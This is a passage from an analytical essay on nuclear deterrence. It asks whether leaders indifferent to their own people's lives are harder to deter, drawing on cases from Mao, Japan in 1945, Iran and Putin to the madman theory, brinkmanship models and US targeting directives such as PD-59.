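Others relied on a remark attributed to Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, that he would let Iran burn so long as Islam triumphed. The historian Shaul Bakhash looked for the original and could not find it. By 2012 the conclusion was common among American hawks. Carpenter (2012), in *China's nukes in the 1960s*, quotes Richard Grenell, a former spokesman for Mitt Romney, as saying that Iran "would surely use" nuclear weapons if it had them. Carpenter compares the alarm with Washington's fear of Mao.

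Iran's conduct in its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988 is better evidence than these quotations. Iranian commanders sent waves of lightly armed volunteers, many of them teenagers, across minefields and into machine-gun fire, and the government celebrated them as martyrs. Khomeini continued the war for six years after Iraq withdrew from most of the Iranian land it had seized. Iran's leaders were willing to sacrifice other people's lives on a scale that few governments have matched.

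Khomeini accepted a ceasefire with Iraq in July 1988, a decision he compared to drinking poison. Iran had lost a series of battles that spring, Iraqi missiles had driven much of Tehran's population out of the city, and his commanders were asking for weapons the country couldn't get. A government that welcomed mass martyrdom could have kept fighting. Earlier that year Khomeini had ruled that preserving the Islamic state took priority even over prayer and fasting, which suggests he would have seen its destruction as a very great loss.

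In *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009), Andrew Grotto found little evidence that Iran would seek its own destruction. Iran's behavior in June 2025 also counts against this view. After the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and it accepted a ceasefire with Israel within about a day. A weak government that wants to survive would behave like this. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its restraint can't prove what it would do with them, but those who expect it to seek its own destruction have to explain why it has passed up so many chances.

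### Japan in 1945

Japan's government fought on in 1945 while American bombers burned its cities, which makes it the hardest case for the view that killing civilians will sooner or later move their government. On the night of 9 March the bombers burned down much of eastern Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. By August they had burned large parts of more than sixty cities. Japan's leaders knew they could not win, but they hoped that a great battle on the beaches of Kyushu would kill enough Americans to get them better terms, relying on Washington to care more about its dead than they did about their own.

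On 13 August 1945, after both atomic bombs had been dropped, Vice-Admiral Ōnishi Takijirō, who had organised the first kamikaze units, told the foreign minister that Japan could still win if it was ready to sacrifice 20 million lives.

Historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered in August 1945. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union, which Japanese leaders had hoped would mediate, declared war on the 8th and invaded Manchuria on the 9th. The six men of the Supreme War Council were meeting that morning when they heard that a second bomb had hit Nagasaki. They split three to three on what conditions to demand, and Emperor Hirohito broke the tie that night. Sadao Asada has argued that the bomb did most to bring about the surrender, partly because it let the army give in without admitting that it had lost on the battlefield. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing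 the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended the hope of mediation and threatened Japan with communist occupation.

The leaders' own statements support both accounts. In his broadcast to the nation, the Emperor spoke of "a new and most cruel bomb". In his message to the armed forces two days later, he mentioned the Soviet entry into the war but not the bomb. Navy minister Yonai Mitsumasa privately called the bomb and the Soviet entry gifts from heaven, because they let the government end the war without saying that conditions at home were the reason. He was evidently worried about what hungry and exhausted people might do, a concern that falls under instrumental value, k.

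In 1946 Hirohito gave his aides two reasons for surrendering. He said that if the war went on, the Japanese people would perish and he would be unable to protect them. He also said that if the Americans landed near Ise Bay, they might capture the shrines that held the sacred mirror and sword of the imperial regalia. He had an obvious motive for mentioning the people, because he might still have faced trial as a war criminal. He had much less reason to invent a concern for the regalia, so that concern was probably sincere.

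The deaths of several hundred thousand civilians from March to August did not lead the council to accept defeat. This is consistent with leaders who placed very little value on their people's lives, but also with leaders who had staked everything on one last battle and expected an occupation to abolish the throne and put them on trial. Bombing also had less force as a threat because it had already destroyed most of what it could, and surrendering could not save cities that had already burned.

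### What studies of bombing found

Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) compared more than thirty air campaigns, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991, by how exposed the target's civilians and military strategy were and whether its government gave in. It also examined five wars in detail, including the one against Japan. Pape found that bombing civilians hardly ever produced concessions. Governments gave way when bombing and other military pressure convinced them that they could not hold the territory they were fighting for, which is coercion by denial. He thought Japan surrendered because of the naval blockade, the threat of invasion and the Soviet attack, and would have done so at about the same time without the atomic bombs.

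Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the idea statistically in 2001, using 53 attempts to coerce a target with air power between 1917 and 1999. They used multivariate probit, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of success when the others are held fixed. Targets were more likely to give in when their forces were more vulnerable, but the vulnerability of their civilians made no detectable difference.

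These results would make sense if leaders generally placed little value on their people's lives, or if ordinary bombing kills too few people to outweigh what governments go to war for. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations. The samples are small, and the two studies cover many of the same campaigns, so they don't independently confirm each other. Researchers also have to judge how vulnerable civilians were and whether a government gave in because of the bombing, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases.

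Counting the civilians at risk in a war can miss that the leader who most wants it to continue may govern another country. In the Korean War, that leader was Stalin. American bombing had flattened most of North Korea's cities by 1952, and Kim Il Sung wanted an armistice. But according to the Soviet minutes, Stalin told Zhou Enlai that August that the North Koreans had "lost nothing, except for casualties". The fighting went on until July 1953, four months after Stalin's death.

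Conventional bombing is a poor guide to nuclear threats. It usually kills a small share of the population over months or years, which gives the government time to build shelters and the population time to get used to it. A nuclear attack could kill a quarter of the people in an afternoon. It could also kill the leaders and destroy their army and their state, so L would rise along with the deaths. Pape limited his conclusion to conventional weapons and expected nuclear threats against civilians to work much better, as long as the target believed them.

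Whether a threat works also depends on what it demands. Most bombing campaigns are meant to make a government give up something it is already fighting for, often after it has told its people that the cause is worth any sacrifice. Nuclear deterrence usually requires a government only to leave things as they are. Failed threats are also much easier to find than successful ones, because a threat that succeeds without any bombing may leave no campaign for researchers to count.

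### Russia under Putin

A personalist leader is a ruler who holds power personally rather than through a party or army that could replace him. McDermott (2023), in *Why Is Vladimir Putin So Difficult to Deter?*, argues that such leaders are easier to provoke and harder to deter. They fear a coup more than a foreign attack, so they choose loyal advisers over competent ones. Flattery inflates their view of their abilities, and no court or parliament checks what they do. Narcissism leads them to think about what suits them and ignore the harm to their country. She gives the example of Putin throwing men into battle in Ukraine without regard for the waste of lives.

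These mechanisms affect different parts of the calculation. Narcissism lowers w. Having no one to answer to lowers k, as selectorate theory would also predict. Bad advice makes a leader underestimate the danger without changing w or k.

Most of McDermott's evidence concerns sanctions and diplomacy, which failed to get Putin out of Ukraine or to make Kim Jong Un give up his nuclear weapons. These were attempts at compellence, and a leader who can't be forced to give something up may still be deterred from attacking. The evidence on deterrence is more reassuring. Western weapons reached Ukraine through Poland, and Russia bombed them after they crossed the border instead of attacking a NATO country. Putin also made repeated nuclear threats in 2022 and carried out none of them. He may never have intended to, but he behaved as if a war with NATO would be bad for him.

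The scale of Russia's losses in Ukraine is the main reason to think Putin doesn't care about Russian lives. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025, including between 275,000 and 325,000 dead. Journalists at Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service, who count only soldiers they can identify by name, had counted more than 150,000 deaths by then. Neither figure covers 2026. By comparison, the Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers in nine years in Afghanistan.

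These numbers are weak evidence of how Putin would respond to a threat against cities. If we ignore any direct loss, a leader who accepts 300,000 certain deaths to gain a province worth 10, in the units of the earlier examples, must have a w and k that total less than about 33 for each million deaths. The leader whom a threat to cities easily deterred had a total of 1.1, so a ruler could care thirty times as much as that leader did and still fight the war. Russia's dead in Ukraine amount to about 0.2 percent of its population, while the destruction McNamara planned for would kill more than a hundred times as many.

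Smaller gains make the limit tighter, and by 2025 Putin was accepting very heavy losses for thin strips of land. But he may have expected the Ukrainian army to collapse eventually, in which case he was accepting those losses for more than the strips. He seems to have expected a short war in February 2022, so his decision to invade is even weaker evidence that he was willing to lose hundreds of thousands of men.

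Putin has been careful about whose lives he risks. When he called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. He then relied mainly on prisoners and on volunteers, whom the state attracts with signing bonuses worth years of pay in poor regions. If he gave no thought to Russian deaths, he would have no reason to pay so much for recruits he could conscript. He seems to be trying to avoid trouble from the people whose support or obedience he needs, a disproportionate number of whom live in Moscow and St Petersburg. Those cities have lost relatively few soldiers for their size, but they would be among the first targets in a nuclear war.

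Putin has said things about nuclear war that sound a little like Mao. In October 2018 he told a conference that if someone attacked Russia with nuclear weapons, Russians would go to heaven as martyrs while the aggressors would just drop dead. He was talking about retaliating after an attack had already begun. In a film earlier that year he had asked why anyone would need a world without Russia. Unlike Mao, who had taken comfort in the people who would be left, Putin was saying that survivors elsewhere would be no comfort if his country were gone.

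## How indifference changes resolve in a crisis, and why leaders may pretend to it

When two nuclear-armed governments quarrel over a city or an island, neither can easily threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately, because the other could retaliate. Schelling argued that they can still threaten each other with a shared danger. Each alert or troop movement adds to the chance that an accident, a false alarm or a disobedient officer will start a war neither government wants. Strategists call this contest brinkmanship. It continues until one side finds the danger too great and gives way, or war breaks out. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines resolve as the highest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that a state will accept in order to prevail.

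A leader who doesn't mind losing the population in a war has less to fear from that war than one who does. This seems to imply that the indifferent leader will hold out longer and win, and that other leaders would benefit from seeming indifferent too.

### How much risk a leader will run

Suppose a leader who stands firm faces a chance r of war, and otherwise gets what they want. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r) × win + r × war, and the leader prefers it to giving way as long as

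r < (win − yield) / (win − war)

The right-hand side is the leader's critical risk, which measures resolve. The numerator is what the leader would lose by yielding instead of winning, and the denominator is what they would lose by ending up at war instead of winning. The idea goes back to early work on threats at RAND. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, treats a threat as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish the victim's choice. Whether the victim should resist depends on how likely the punishment seems.

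Suppose winning is worth 10 and yielding is worth 0. Two leaders each stand to lose 100 million people in a war, and each would lose 10 in labour and support and 20 personally. The first also minds the deaths themselves, with a value weight of 1.6 per million, so war is worth −190 to that leader. The second has a value weight of zero, so war is worth −30. Rather than yield, the first would accept a risk of war of up to 10/200, or 5 percent, and the second up to 10/40, or 25 percent.

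Now suppose the first leader would lose 40 by yielding, perhaps because a coup would follow. That leader's critical risk becomes 50/200, which is also 25 percent.

| Leader | Yield | War | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the population, ordinary stakes | 0 | −190 | 5% |
| Indifferent, ordinary stakes | 0 | −30 | 25% |
| Cares about the population, high stakes | −40 | −190 | 25% |
| Indifferent, ordinary stakes, much more to lose personally | 0 | −190 | 5% |
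| Indifferent, high stakes | −40 | −30 | Over 100% |

If a leader holds out while the danger rises to 20 percent, an opponent can rule out the first and fourth rows, but can't tell whether the leader cares little about people or a great deal about the dispute.

Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 shows how much the consequences of yielding can matter. According to *Tailoring Deterrence* (Faris, 2025), Japanese leaders believed that American measures already under way would cause their country's collapse with or without a war. If yielding is worth −170 and war −190, the critical risk is 90 percent, even for a leader who cares about every death.

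The last row describes a leader who prefers certain war to giving way. Such a leader doesn't need brinkmanship, because the threat to start a war deliberately is already believable. This preference requires both high stakes and a small loss from war. Indifference makes the loss small but doesn't raise the stakes.

### When the indifferent side loses

An indifferent leader who would personally lose enough in a war may be no more willing to run risks than a caring one. In the fourth row, the leader's direct loss is 180 instead of 20, perhaps because the other side can find the bunker or because the army would be destroyed along with the state. This lowers the critical risk from 25 percent to 5 percent.

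The caring leader may also have more at stake. If that leader would lose 60 by yielding, they tolerate a risk of 35 percent and can outlast an indifferent opponent who stops at 25 percent. Leaders defending their own territory often have this advantage, because losing it usually hurts them more than failing to take it would hurt the attacker.

These comparisons assume that each side knows the other's resolve, but Powell shows that if they did, there would be no crisis. The less resolute side would know that it would eventually give way, so it would do better to give way at the start, before either side ran any risk. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. A leader who can tolerate a 5 percent chance of war may hold on because they think their opponent is bluffing, then give up when the danger reaches 5 percent, unless war has already started. Two leaders who can each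 tolerate a 25 percent chance, and who each expect the other to quit, could push the danger that high.

Misjudgement can also make the firmer side lose. A leader with a critical risk of 25 percent who believes the opponent's is 35 percent will give way immediately, even if the opponent's is really 5 percent. Powell's earlier paper, *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, questioned the assumption that the most resolute state prevails. It modelled a crisis in which each side is unsure of the other's resolve.

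Indifference also makes war more likely. Powell's study of missile defence explains why, although he was writing about a government that wants to protect its people. A defence reduces what the United States would lose in a war, so its leaders would press their interests harder. He concludes that unless the defence were extremely effective, it would probably increase the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States. An indifferent leader also sees less to lose in a war and so behaves similarly, but the population has no protection. On average, that leader should win more concessions than a caring one but also end up in nuclear war more often.

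### Los Angeles and the cities east of Xi'an

The best-known remark by a Chinese officer about which side would tolerate more harm concerns Los Angeles. Chas Freeman, a retired American diplomat and former assistant secretary of defense, heard it in Beijing in the winter of 1995, when China was trying to intimidate Taiwan. In January 1996 the New York Times reported that, by Freeman's account, a Chinese official had said China could attack Taiwan without American interference because American leaders "care more about Los Angeles than they do about Taiwan".

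Freeman gave a fuller version to the Washington Post in 1998. In it, the officer said the United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons three times in the 1950s, when China couldn't hit back. He said the Americans would not make such threats again because China now could hit back, and "you care a lot more about Los Angeles than Taipei". Press reports named the officer as General Xiong Guangkai, a deputy chief of the General Staff. Both versions come from Freeman, and there is no public Chinese transcript to check them against.

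In the first version, fear for an American city would keep the United States out of any war over Taiwan. In the second, that fear would only stop the United States from threatening to use nuclear weapons first, which is an ordinary claim about deterrence and is compatible with China's own promise not to use them first. People who retell the story as a threat to destroy Los Angeles usually leave out this context.

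In both versions, the officer is describing American values rather than expressing indifference to Chinese deaths. In his account, Taiwan matters little to Americans and losing a city would matter a great deal, so the American critical risk is low. But an American nuclear attack could have killed far more Chinese than China's few missiles could have killed Americans. He must have thought that China had much more at stake, that it minded its losses less, or, as the second version suggests, that the exchange would never begin.

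American behaviour soon contradicted the broader claim. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's main ports, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Clinton was evidently willing to take some risk over Taiwan, though nobody was threatening a nuclear strike.

Major General Zhu Chenghu, who taught at China's National Defense University, went much further in July 2005. He told visiting foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the Americans fired missiles and guided munitions at targets on its territory, which he said included Chinese ships and aircraft. He said that the Chinese would prepare themselves for the destruction of all the cities east of Xi'an, and that the Americans would have to be prepared to lose hundreds of cities.

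His remarks are well sourced, because several reporters heard them. He was probably speaking only for himself. He told the reporters that this was his own opinion, and the foreign ministry also called it a personal view. The government restated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and the university reportedly disciplined him later that year.

Most of China's large cities lie east of Xi'an, so Zhu was describing an enormous loss. He might have meant that China would not much mind losing them, or that Taiwan was worth the loss, or he might have been trying to frighten his audience. At least part of the statement was for effect, because China then had roughly twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, too few to destroy the hundreds of American cities he had threatened.

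### Reasons to pretend

Suppose a leader who can tolerate only 5 percent persuades an opponent that the figure is 25. An opponent who can tolerate 15 percent will give way at once, though they would stand firm and win if they knew the truth. The leader therefore wins the whole prize by pretending to be indifferent, as long as the opponent believes it.

The political scientist James Fearon made this problem central to the theory of war in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". He asked why two governments don't avoid a war by telling each other how determined they are and agreeing on terms that reflect it. One of his answers was that each has an incentive to misrepresent its resolve. A timid government would make the same claims as a determined one, so neither can believe what the other says.

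Ellsberg had written that a threatener could overcome this disbelief by making a binding commitment, staking something they will forfeit if they back down, leaving the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appearing irrational. He added that Hitler succeeded by actually being irrational.

*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) recounts another lecture Ellsberg gave that month, "The Political Uses of Madness", in which he distinguished two ways of seeming mad. One blackmailer is unpredictable, and the victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Another is perfectly consistent but has unusual values, such as complete indifference to losses in war. The first blackmailer's threat may need very little credibility. If the victim would lose 1,000 in a war and winning is still worth 10, the victim's critical risk is just under 1 percent, so the unpredictable blackmailer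 would get his way. A 1 percent chance of war would not be enough against the leader in the earlier example, who tolerates 5 percent.

Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the idea as a warning about how America's enemies might behave, not as a recommendation to American leaders. Schelling argued more generally that seeming fully rational and self-controlled could be a handicap in deterrence. He pointed to patients in mental hospitals who get their way by threatening to hurt themselves.

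Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, illustrated the point with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described a player who gets into the car visibly drunk, wears dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is at speed. If the other driver sees this, he has to swerve. Kahn added that the player has a problem if the other driver isn't looking, or has thrown away his own wheel. The player may value his life as much as anyone, and he doesn't pretend otherwise, but he has shown that he can no longer act to save it.

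### Nixon's secret alert and Khrushchev's blank look

Richard Nixon gave the madman theory its name, according to a 1978 memoir by his aide H. R. Haldeman. Haldeman recalled Nixon saying in 1968 that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. They would hear that Nixon was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. This is one man's memory of a conversation ten years earlier. It describes a plan to feign a loss of self-control, and nothing in it suggests that Nixon wanted Hanoi to think he didn't value American lives.

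In October 1969 Nixon secretly put part of the American nuclear force on alert, hoping to alarm the Soviet government into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, explain why this failed. Nixon knew that the American public and America's allies would object, so he chose forces that he could alert without their noticing. Soviet officials saw that something was happening but had no idea why, and their policy on Vietnam did not change. The signal failed much as a threat does in Kahn's game of chicken when the other driver isn't looking. China's nuclear forces also went on alert that month, for fear of a Soviet attack, so Moscow could have connected the American alert with something other than Vietnam. The alert's relaxed safety rules also contributed to a near-accident with a nuclear-armed B-52.

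Even a clear signal might not have convinced Moscow. Nixon had been in national politics for more than twenty years and was known as a shrewd operator. One Soviet official later said Nixon regularly used alerts and leaks to exaggerate his intentions.

Khrushchev's behavior when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961 was closer to feigned indifference. Seitz and Talmadge quote Kennedy recalling that he warned Khrushchev that seventy million people could die within ten minutes of a nuclear exchange, and that Khrushchev responded only with a look that seemed to mean "So what?" Khrushchev wanted the Western powers out of West Berlin. He had been making drunken threats about it since 1958, and before the summit he had talked of wiping out West Germany.

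Some Western officials thought Khrushchev might mean his threats. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, compared him to Hitler. But Seitz and Talmadge argue that American leaders eventually decided Khrushchev wouldn't deliberately start a nuclear war that would devastate his own country, and that his bullying strengthened Kennedy's determination. In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which allowed Khrushchev to drop his demand. That October the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever made, which was meant to support the demand he had already given up.

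### Whether a reputation for madness helps

Formal models suggest that leaders can benefit from pretending. In one that McManus cites, by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo, a rational leader sometimes gets a better bargain by acting like someone who always chooses the most aggressive option. The historical evidence is much less favourable to the tactic.

McManus suggests that the kind of madness opponents see in a leader matters. They may think the leader calculates normally but has extreme preferences, or doesn't weigh consequences at all. For McManus, extreme preferences include an unusually low cost of war, an unusually high valuation of the issue, and an unusually high tolerance for risk. Opponents may also see the madness in one dispute or in everything the leader does. She expects leaders to gain most from extreme preferences about a single issue.

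McManus's example is Hitler in 1938, when foreign leaders thought he was extreme mainly about uniting Germans in one state. Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, assuming this would satisfy him. When he occupied Prague the following March, Britain gave up that assumption and promised to defend Poland. By contrast, American officials thought Saddam Hussein was extreme about everything and Muammar Gaddafi was irrational about everything, and the United States attacked both. She chose one leader to illustrate each type, so her cases make the theory plausible but don't test it. The United States was also far stronger than Iraq or Libya.

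If she is right, a reputation for indifference to one's own people is a bad one to have. A leader who doesn't mind losing cities can use that advantage in every dispute, so giving way once only invites another demand, whereas a leader who cares intensely about one island may stop after getting it. In the table, indifference and high stakes both produce a critical risk of 25 percent, but an opponent has more reason to give way to the leader with high stakes.

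McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, statistically tested the effects of a leader's reputation for madness, measured by how often news reports used words for madness to describe that leader. McManus first used 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders from the 1980s to 2010 to test whether one started a militarised dispute with the other, then used 759 disputes to test whether the target responded with military action.

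Leaders with a reputation for madness were more likely to become targets, especially if the reputation was strong. When leaders with a strong reputation started a dispute, their opponents were also more likely to fight back. A slight reputation made no clear difference overall, but it helped leaders whose countries held less than about 40 percent of the pair's combined military power. This last result comes from a corrected analysis, because a coding error had originally led McManus to the opposite finding about military strength.

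The results for strong reputations depend on few cases. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with a leader in that category, and Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influenced the first test. Journalists may also call leaders mad because those leaders keep getting into disputes. McManus used each leader's reputation from the year before and controlled for recent disputes, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

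One of her less noticed results is especially hard to reconcile with the madman theory. When challenged, leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than others to respond with force. Leaders who really didn't mind the harm war causes should have been more likely to. The finding weakens in some of her alternative tests, but it suggests that opponents sometimes mistake a fairly cautious leader for a madman.

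McManus thinks strong reputations for madness backfire because others don't believe the leader's promises of peace. Seitz and Talmadge call this the assurance problem. A threat works only if the victim thinks yielding will make them safe. If the threatener may attack anyway, the victim gains little by yielding and may prefer to fight before the threatener gets stronger. In the formula, this lowers the value of yielding and so raises the victim's resolve.

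Fear can also make an opponent more aggressive. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?*, the economist Sandeep Baliga distinguishes games of deterrence, in which a frightened opponent backs down, from games of escalation, in which each side arms or attacks because it expects the other to. In an escalation game, a leader who seems not to mind war makes it more likely. Baliga mostly rejects the madman theory and agrees with Schelling that it's better to have a reputation for keeping one's word.

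In *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, Seitz and Talmadge (2025) judged that President Trump's "strategic uncertainty" was also unlikely to get him better deals. But their historical cases mostly concern leaders famous for wild threats, and they don't compare each one with a calmer leader in a similar position. A leader who feigned indifference well might have got a quiet concession and never become an example of the madman theory.

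### What could expose a pretence

To tell whether a leader is really indifferent, an observer should look for actions that would be harder for a pretender to take than for an indifferent leader. Speeches and shows of temper don't distinguish the two, because they are about equally easy for both. According to an essay from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, South Korea's president took North Korea's escalation as evidence that Kim Jong Un's mental state was "uncontrollable", while others concluded the opposite from the same events.

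Leaving a population without shelters may be a more revealing choice, but it is strong evidence of indifference only when war is likely enough to make the sacrifice serious. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 2 percent chance of war, and shelters that would save 30 million people cost 0.5 units. For the caring leader in the earlier example, who loses 1.7 for each million deaths, the shelters are worth 0.02 × 30 × 1.7, or about 1. For the indifferent leader, who loses only 0.1 per million in labour and support, they are worth 0.06. Only the caring leader would normally build them. But a caring leader pretending to be indifferent would lose only about half a unit overall by not building them, which is small compared with a prize of 10.

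Building shelters is weak evidence that a leader cares about the population, since the leader may want to save workers and soldiers, or to convince an enemy that the country can survive a war. The evidence is more useful if we know who the shelters are for. Even an indifferent leader would want shelters for the leadership and the armaments industry, because they protect the leaders themselves and the country's ability to fight. Shelters for pensioners and small children are harder to explain without some concern for their lives, unless the government is worried about public anger.

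Leaders' movements mainly reveal whether they expect an attack and how much they want to survive it. Mao showed that he feared a Soviet bomb when he left Beijing in October 1969, but a ruler who cared only about himself would also have left. A leader who stayed in a threatened capital might be brave, or might know he was in no real danger because the crisis was his own bluff.

Expensive military preparations show that a leader takes the dispute seriously, but not whether the leader is indifferent to deaths among their own population. A leader who cares about those deaths but has a lot at stake in the dispute has as much reason to pay for the preparations. Because the preparations tend to be visible, a leader who is feigning indifference may also pay for them as part of the act. Khrushchev's giant bomb, for example, was both expensive and theatrical.

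Orders that a leader expects to stay secret are much better evidence of indifference than public statements. A leader who is only pretending has less reason to do so in private, so their secret orders should be more cautious. If a leader publicly claims not to fear nuclear war but privately tells the army to avoid one at all costs, the claim was at least partly an act. This evidence usually appears decades too late for the opponent who needed it. Private records also need checking, because officials write them with rivals and historians in mind.

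Peacetime decisions that are certain to kill people are less likely to be a bluff. A leader who cares about his population may forgo some shelters to appear indifferent, but it would make no sense for him to let ten million people starve just to convince foreigners that he doesn't care.

### Whether Mao was pretending

Mao had good reason to pretend indifference. He made his best-known remarks when China had no nuclear weapons and the United States could have bombed it without much fear of a nuclear reply. He couldn't change that balance quickly, but he could try to convince the Americans that bombing China would be useless. His assurance to the Finnish ambassador, during a crisis with the United States, fits this motive best. China was also much the weaker side, and McManus found that a slight reputation for madness can help a state in that position, although her data begin after Mao's death.

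Mao's secret orders during the shelling of Jinmen in 1958 were far more cautious than what he had told his party congress three months earlier. He came close to explaining this contrast in his 1957 Moscow speech, when he said that communists should despise all their enemies strategically but take them all seriously tactically. He meant that people overawed by an enemy's strength would never dare to fight, while people who ignored it in a particular battle would lose. On this view, contempt for the bomb was partly a way of keeping up morale, and Mao published the advice openly.

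Several facts don't fit the idea that Mao was deliberately trying to frighten Washington. His listeners in Moscow were allies, and the party congress was closed to foreigners. He also softened his words for publication in 1963 and again when he spoke to Edgar Snow in 1965, which he would have had little reason to do if he wanted his enemies to think him indifferent. By then, though, China had more to lose from his reputation for indifference, because Soviet leaders were using it to turn other communist parties against him.

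Mao's reputation for indifference didn't make Kennedy more accommodating either. Kennedy's interest in stopping the Chinese bomb by force is an acute case of the assurance problem, since he doubted that threats could restrain Mao once China had it.

Mao probably exaggerated how little he feared nuclear war, but the famine suggests he exaggerated much less about how little he valued ordinary lives. His critical risk was therefore lower than his speeches implied, even if his value weight was nearly as low as they suggested.

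## Threatening what the leader does value

In 1969, Soviet questions about bombing China's nuclear sites alarmed Mao's government more than talk of billions of deaths had. This suggests threatening an indifferent leader with the loss of something the leader would hate to lose. In the deterrence inequality, this means raising the direct loss, L, instead of the number of deaths, D.

Threatening military targets instead of cities can reduce the leader's loss from deaths but make the threat more believable. Take the earlier leader with a value weight of zero, who would gain 10 by acting and loses 0.1 in labour and support for each million deaths. If this leader thinks retaliation has an even chance, the total loss must exceed 20 to deter him or her. An attack on cities that killed 60 million people would account for 6 of that, so the direct loss would have to exceed 14. An attack on military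 targets that killed 15 million would account for 1.5, so the direct loss would have to exceed 18.5. But the leader may think the attack on military targets is more likely to be carried out, because a country that spares its enemy's cities has some hope of keeping its own. If the leader puts the chance of retaliation at four in five, the total loss must exceed 12.5, so the direct loss must exceed 11.

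### From Soviet cities to Soviet power

American officials began moving away from McNamara's assured-destruction standard in January 1974, when President Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). He wanted nuclear options smaller than an all-out attack. A later review in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy* credits him with the first single national policy for using both long-range and regional nuclear weapons.

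That April his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, issued detailed guidance. Payne (2023), in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for "Tripolar" Deterrence*, quotes its instruction not to target civilians "per se" or make homes an objective. Schlesinger told planners to aim at military forces, political and military leaders, and about 70 percent of the industry that supported the enemy's war effort. A ruler who doesn't mind losing people may still not want to rule a country too poor to compete with its rivals. But most of the factories were in cities, so the attack would still have killed an enormous number of people.

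President Carter ordered a new review of nuclear targeting in 1977, and his defence secretary, Harold Brown, sent him the results the next year in *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (Brown, 1978). Its drafters admitted that "we are not sure what deters the Soviets". They doubted that threatening to destroy Soviet people and industry was the most effective threat, especially in anything less than all-out war. They thought Soviet commanders were seriously planning to fight and win a nuclear war, so they recommended making victory look as unlikely as possible to Soviet leaders.

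Brown did not rule out a return to threatening the population. He told Carter that if the Soviet Union went further with its plans to shelter and evacuate its people, the United States would have to consider explicitly targeting some of them. The review's reason is that a surviving skilled workforce would help the country recover, so the population would have instrumental value, k, even to leaders who felt no compassion for it.

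Carter's advisers disagreed about what Soviet leaders feared. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and secretary of state Cyrus Vance agreed at an April 1979 meeting that the threat to the Soviet population was what really deterred Moscow, but Brown disagreed. Brzezinski still pushed for the new policy because he thought all-out nuclear war was more likely if it was the only kind the United States could fight. So someone could support the change without believing that Soviet leaders were indifferent to their people.

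On 25 July 1980, Carter signed *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (PD-59), which aimed to make any adversary recognise that no likely outcome would be a victory "on any plausible definition of victory" (Carter, 1980). He directed most of the first response at nuclear forces, command posts, conventional armies and the industries that supplied them. Preventing Soviet economic recovery was no longer a priority. He also told planners to prepare attacks on the Soviet system of political control, and a president could launch these attacks at once or hold them back.

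The directive was secret, but Soviet leaders had to know about the policy for it to deter them. Brown had named it the "countervailing strategy" in his public report of January 1979. In May 1980 Brzezinski told Carter in *Nuclear Employment Policy* that Brown could use the directive in public statements to show that America would not be "paralyzed in a crisis between cataclysmic options and capitulation". After newspapers learned of it in August, Brown explained the strategy at the Naval War College as an evolution of existing policy. In Senate testimony three years later, he listed what Soviet leaders seemed to value: their nuclear and conventional forces, the hardened shelters for their control centres, and their own lives.

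In October 1981 Ronald Reagan replaced PD-59 with his own directive, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, which said that the United States and its allies "must prevail" if attacked with nuclear weapons. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, publicly described the threat in much the same terms as Brown had.

After the Cold War, American officials faced several very different opponents. "Tailored deterrence" means fitting the threat to a particular opponent's values and circumstances. Payne used the idea in a 1996 book, and the Pentagon adopted the term in its 2006 defence review. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, the Trump administration judged that Kim Jong Un cared above all about his regime's survival and warned that a North Korean nuclear attack would end that regime. The Biden administration repeated the warning in its 2022 review,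 as well as the promise not to target civilians intentionally. For China, it aimed instead to keep Beijing from concluding that even a limited nuclear strike could bring an advantage. In his 2024 guidance on nuclear employment, which the Pentagon summarised publicly that November, Biden told planners to prepare to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time.

### The Moscow criterion

In the 1970s Britain had four submarines armed with Polaris missiles but could count on keeping only one at sea, with sixteen missiles aboard. That was too few to copy the American target list, so British planners adopted what became known as the Moscow criterion, the requirement that Britain be able to destroy the Soviet capital without American help.

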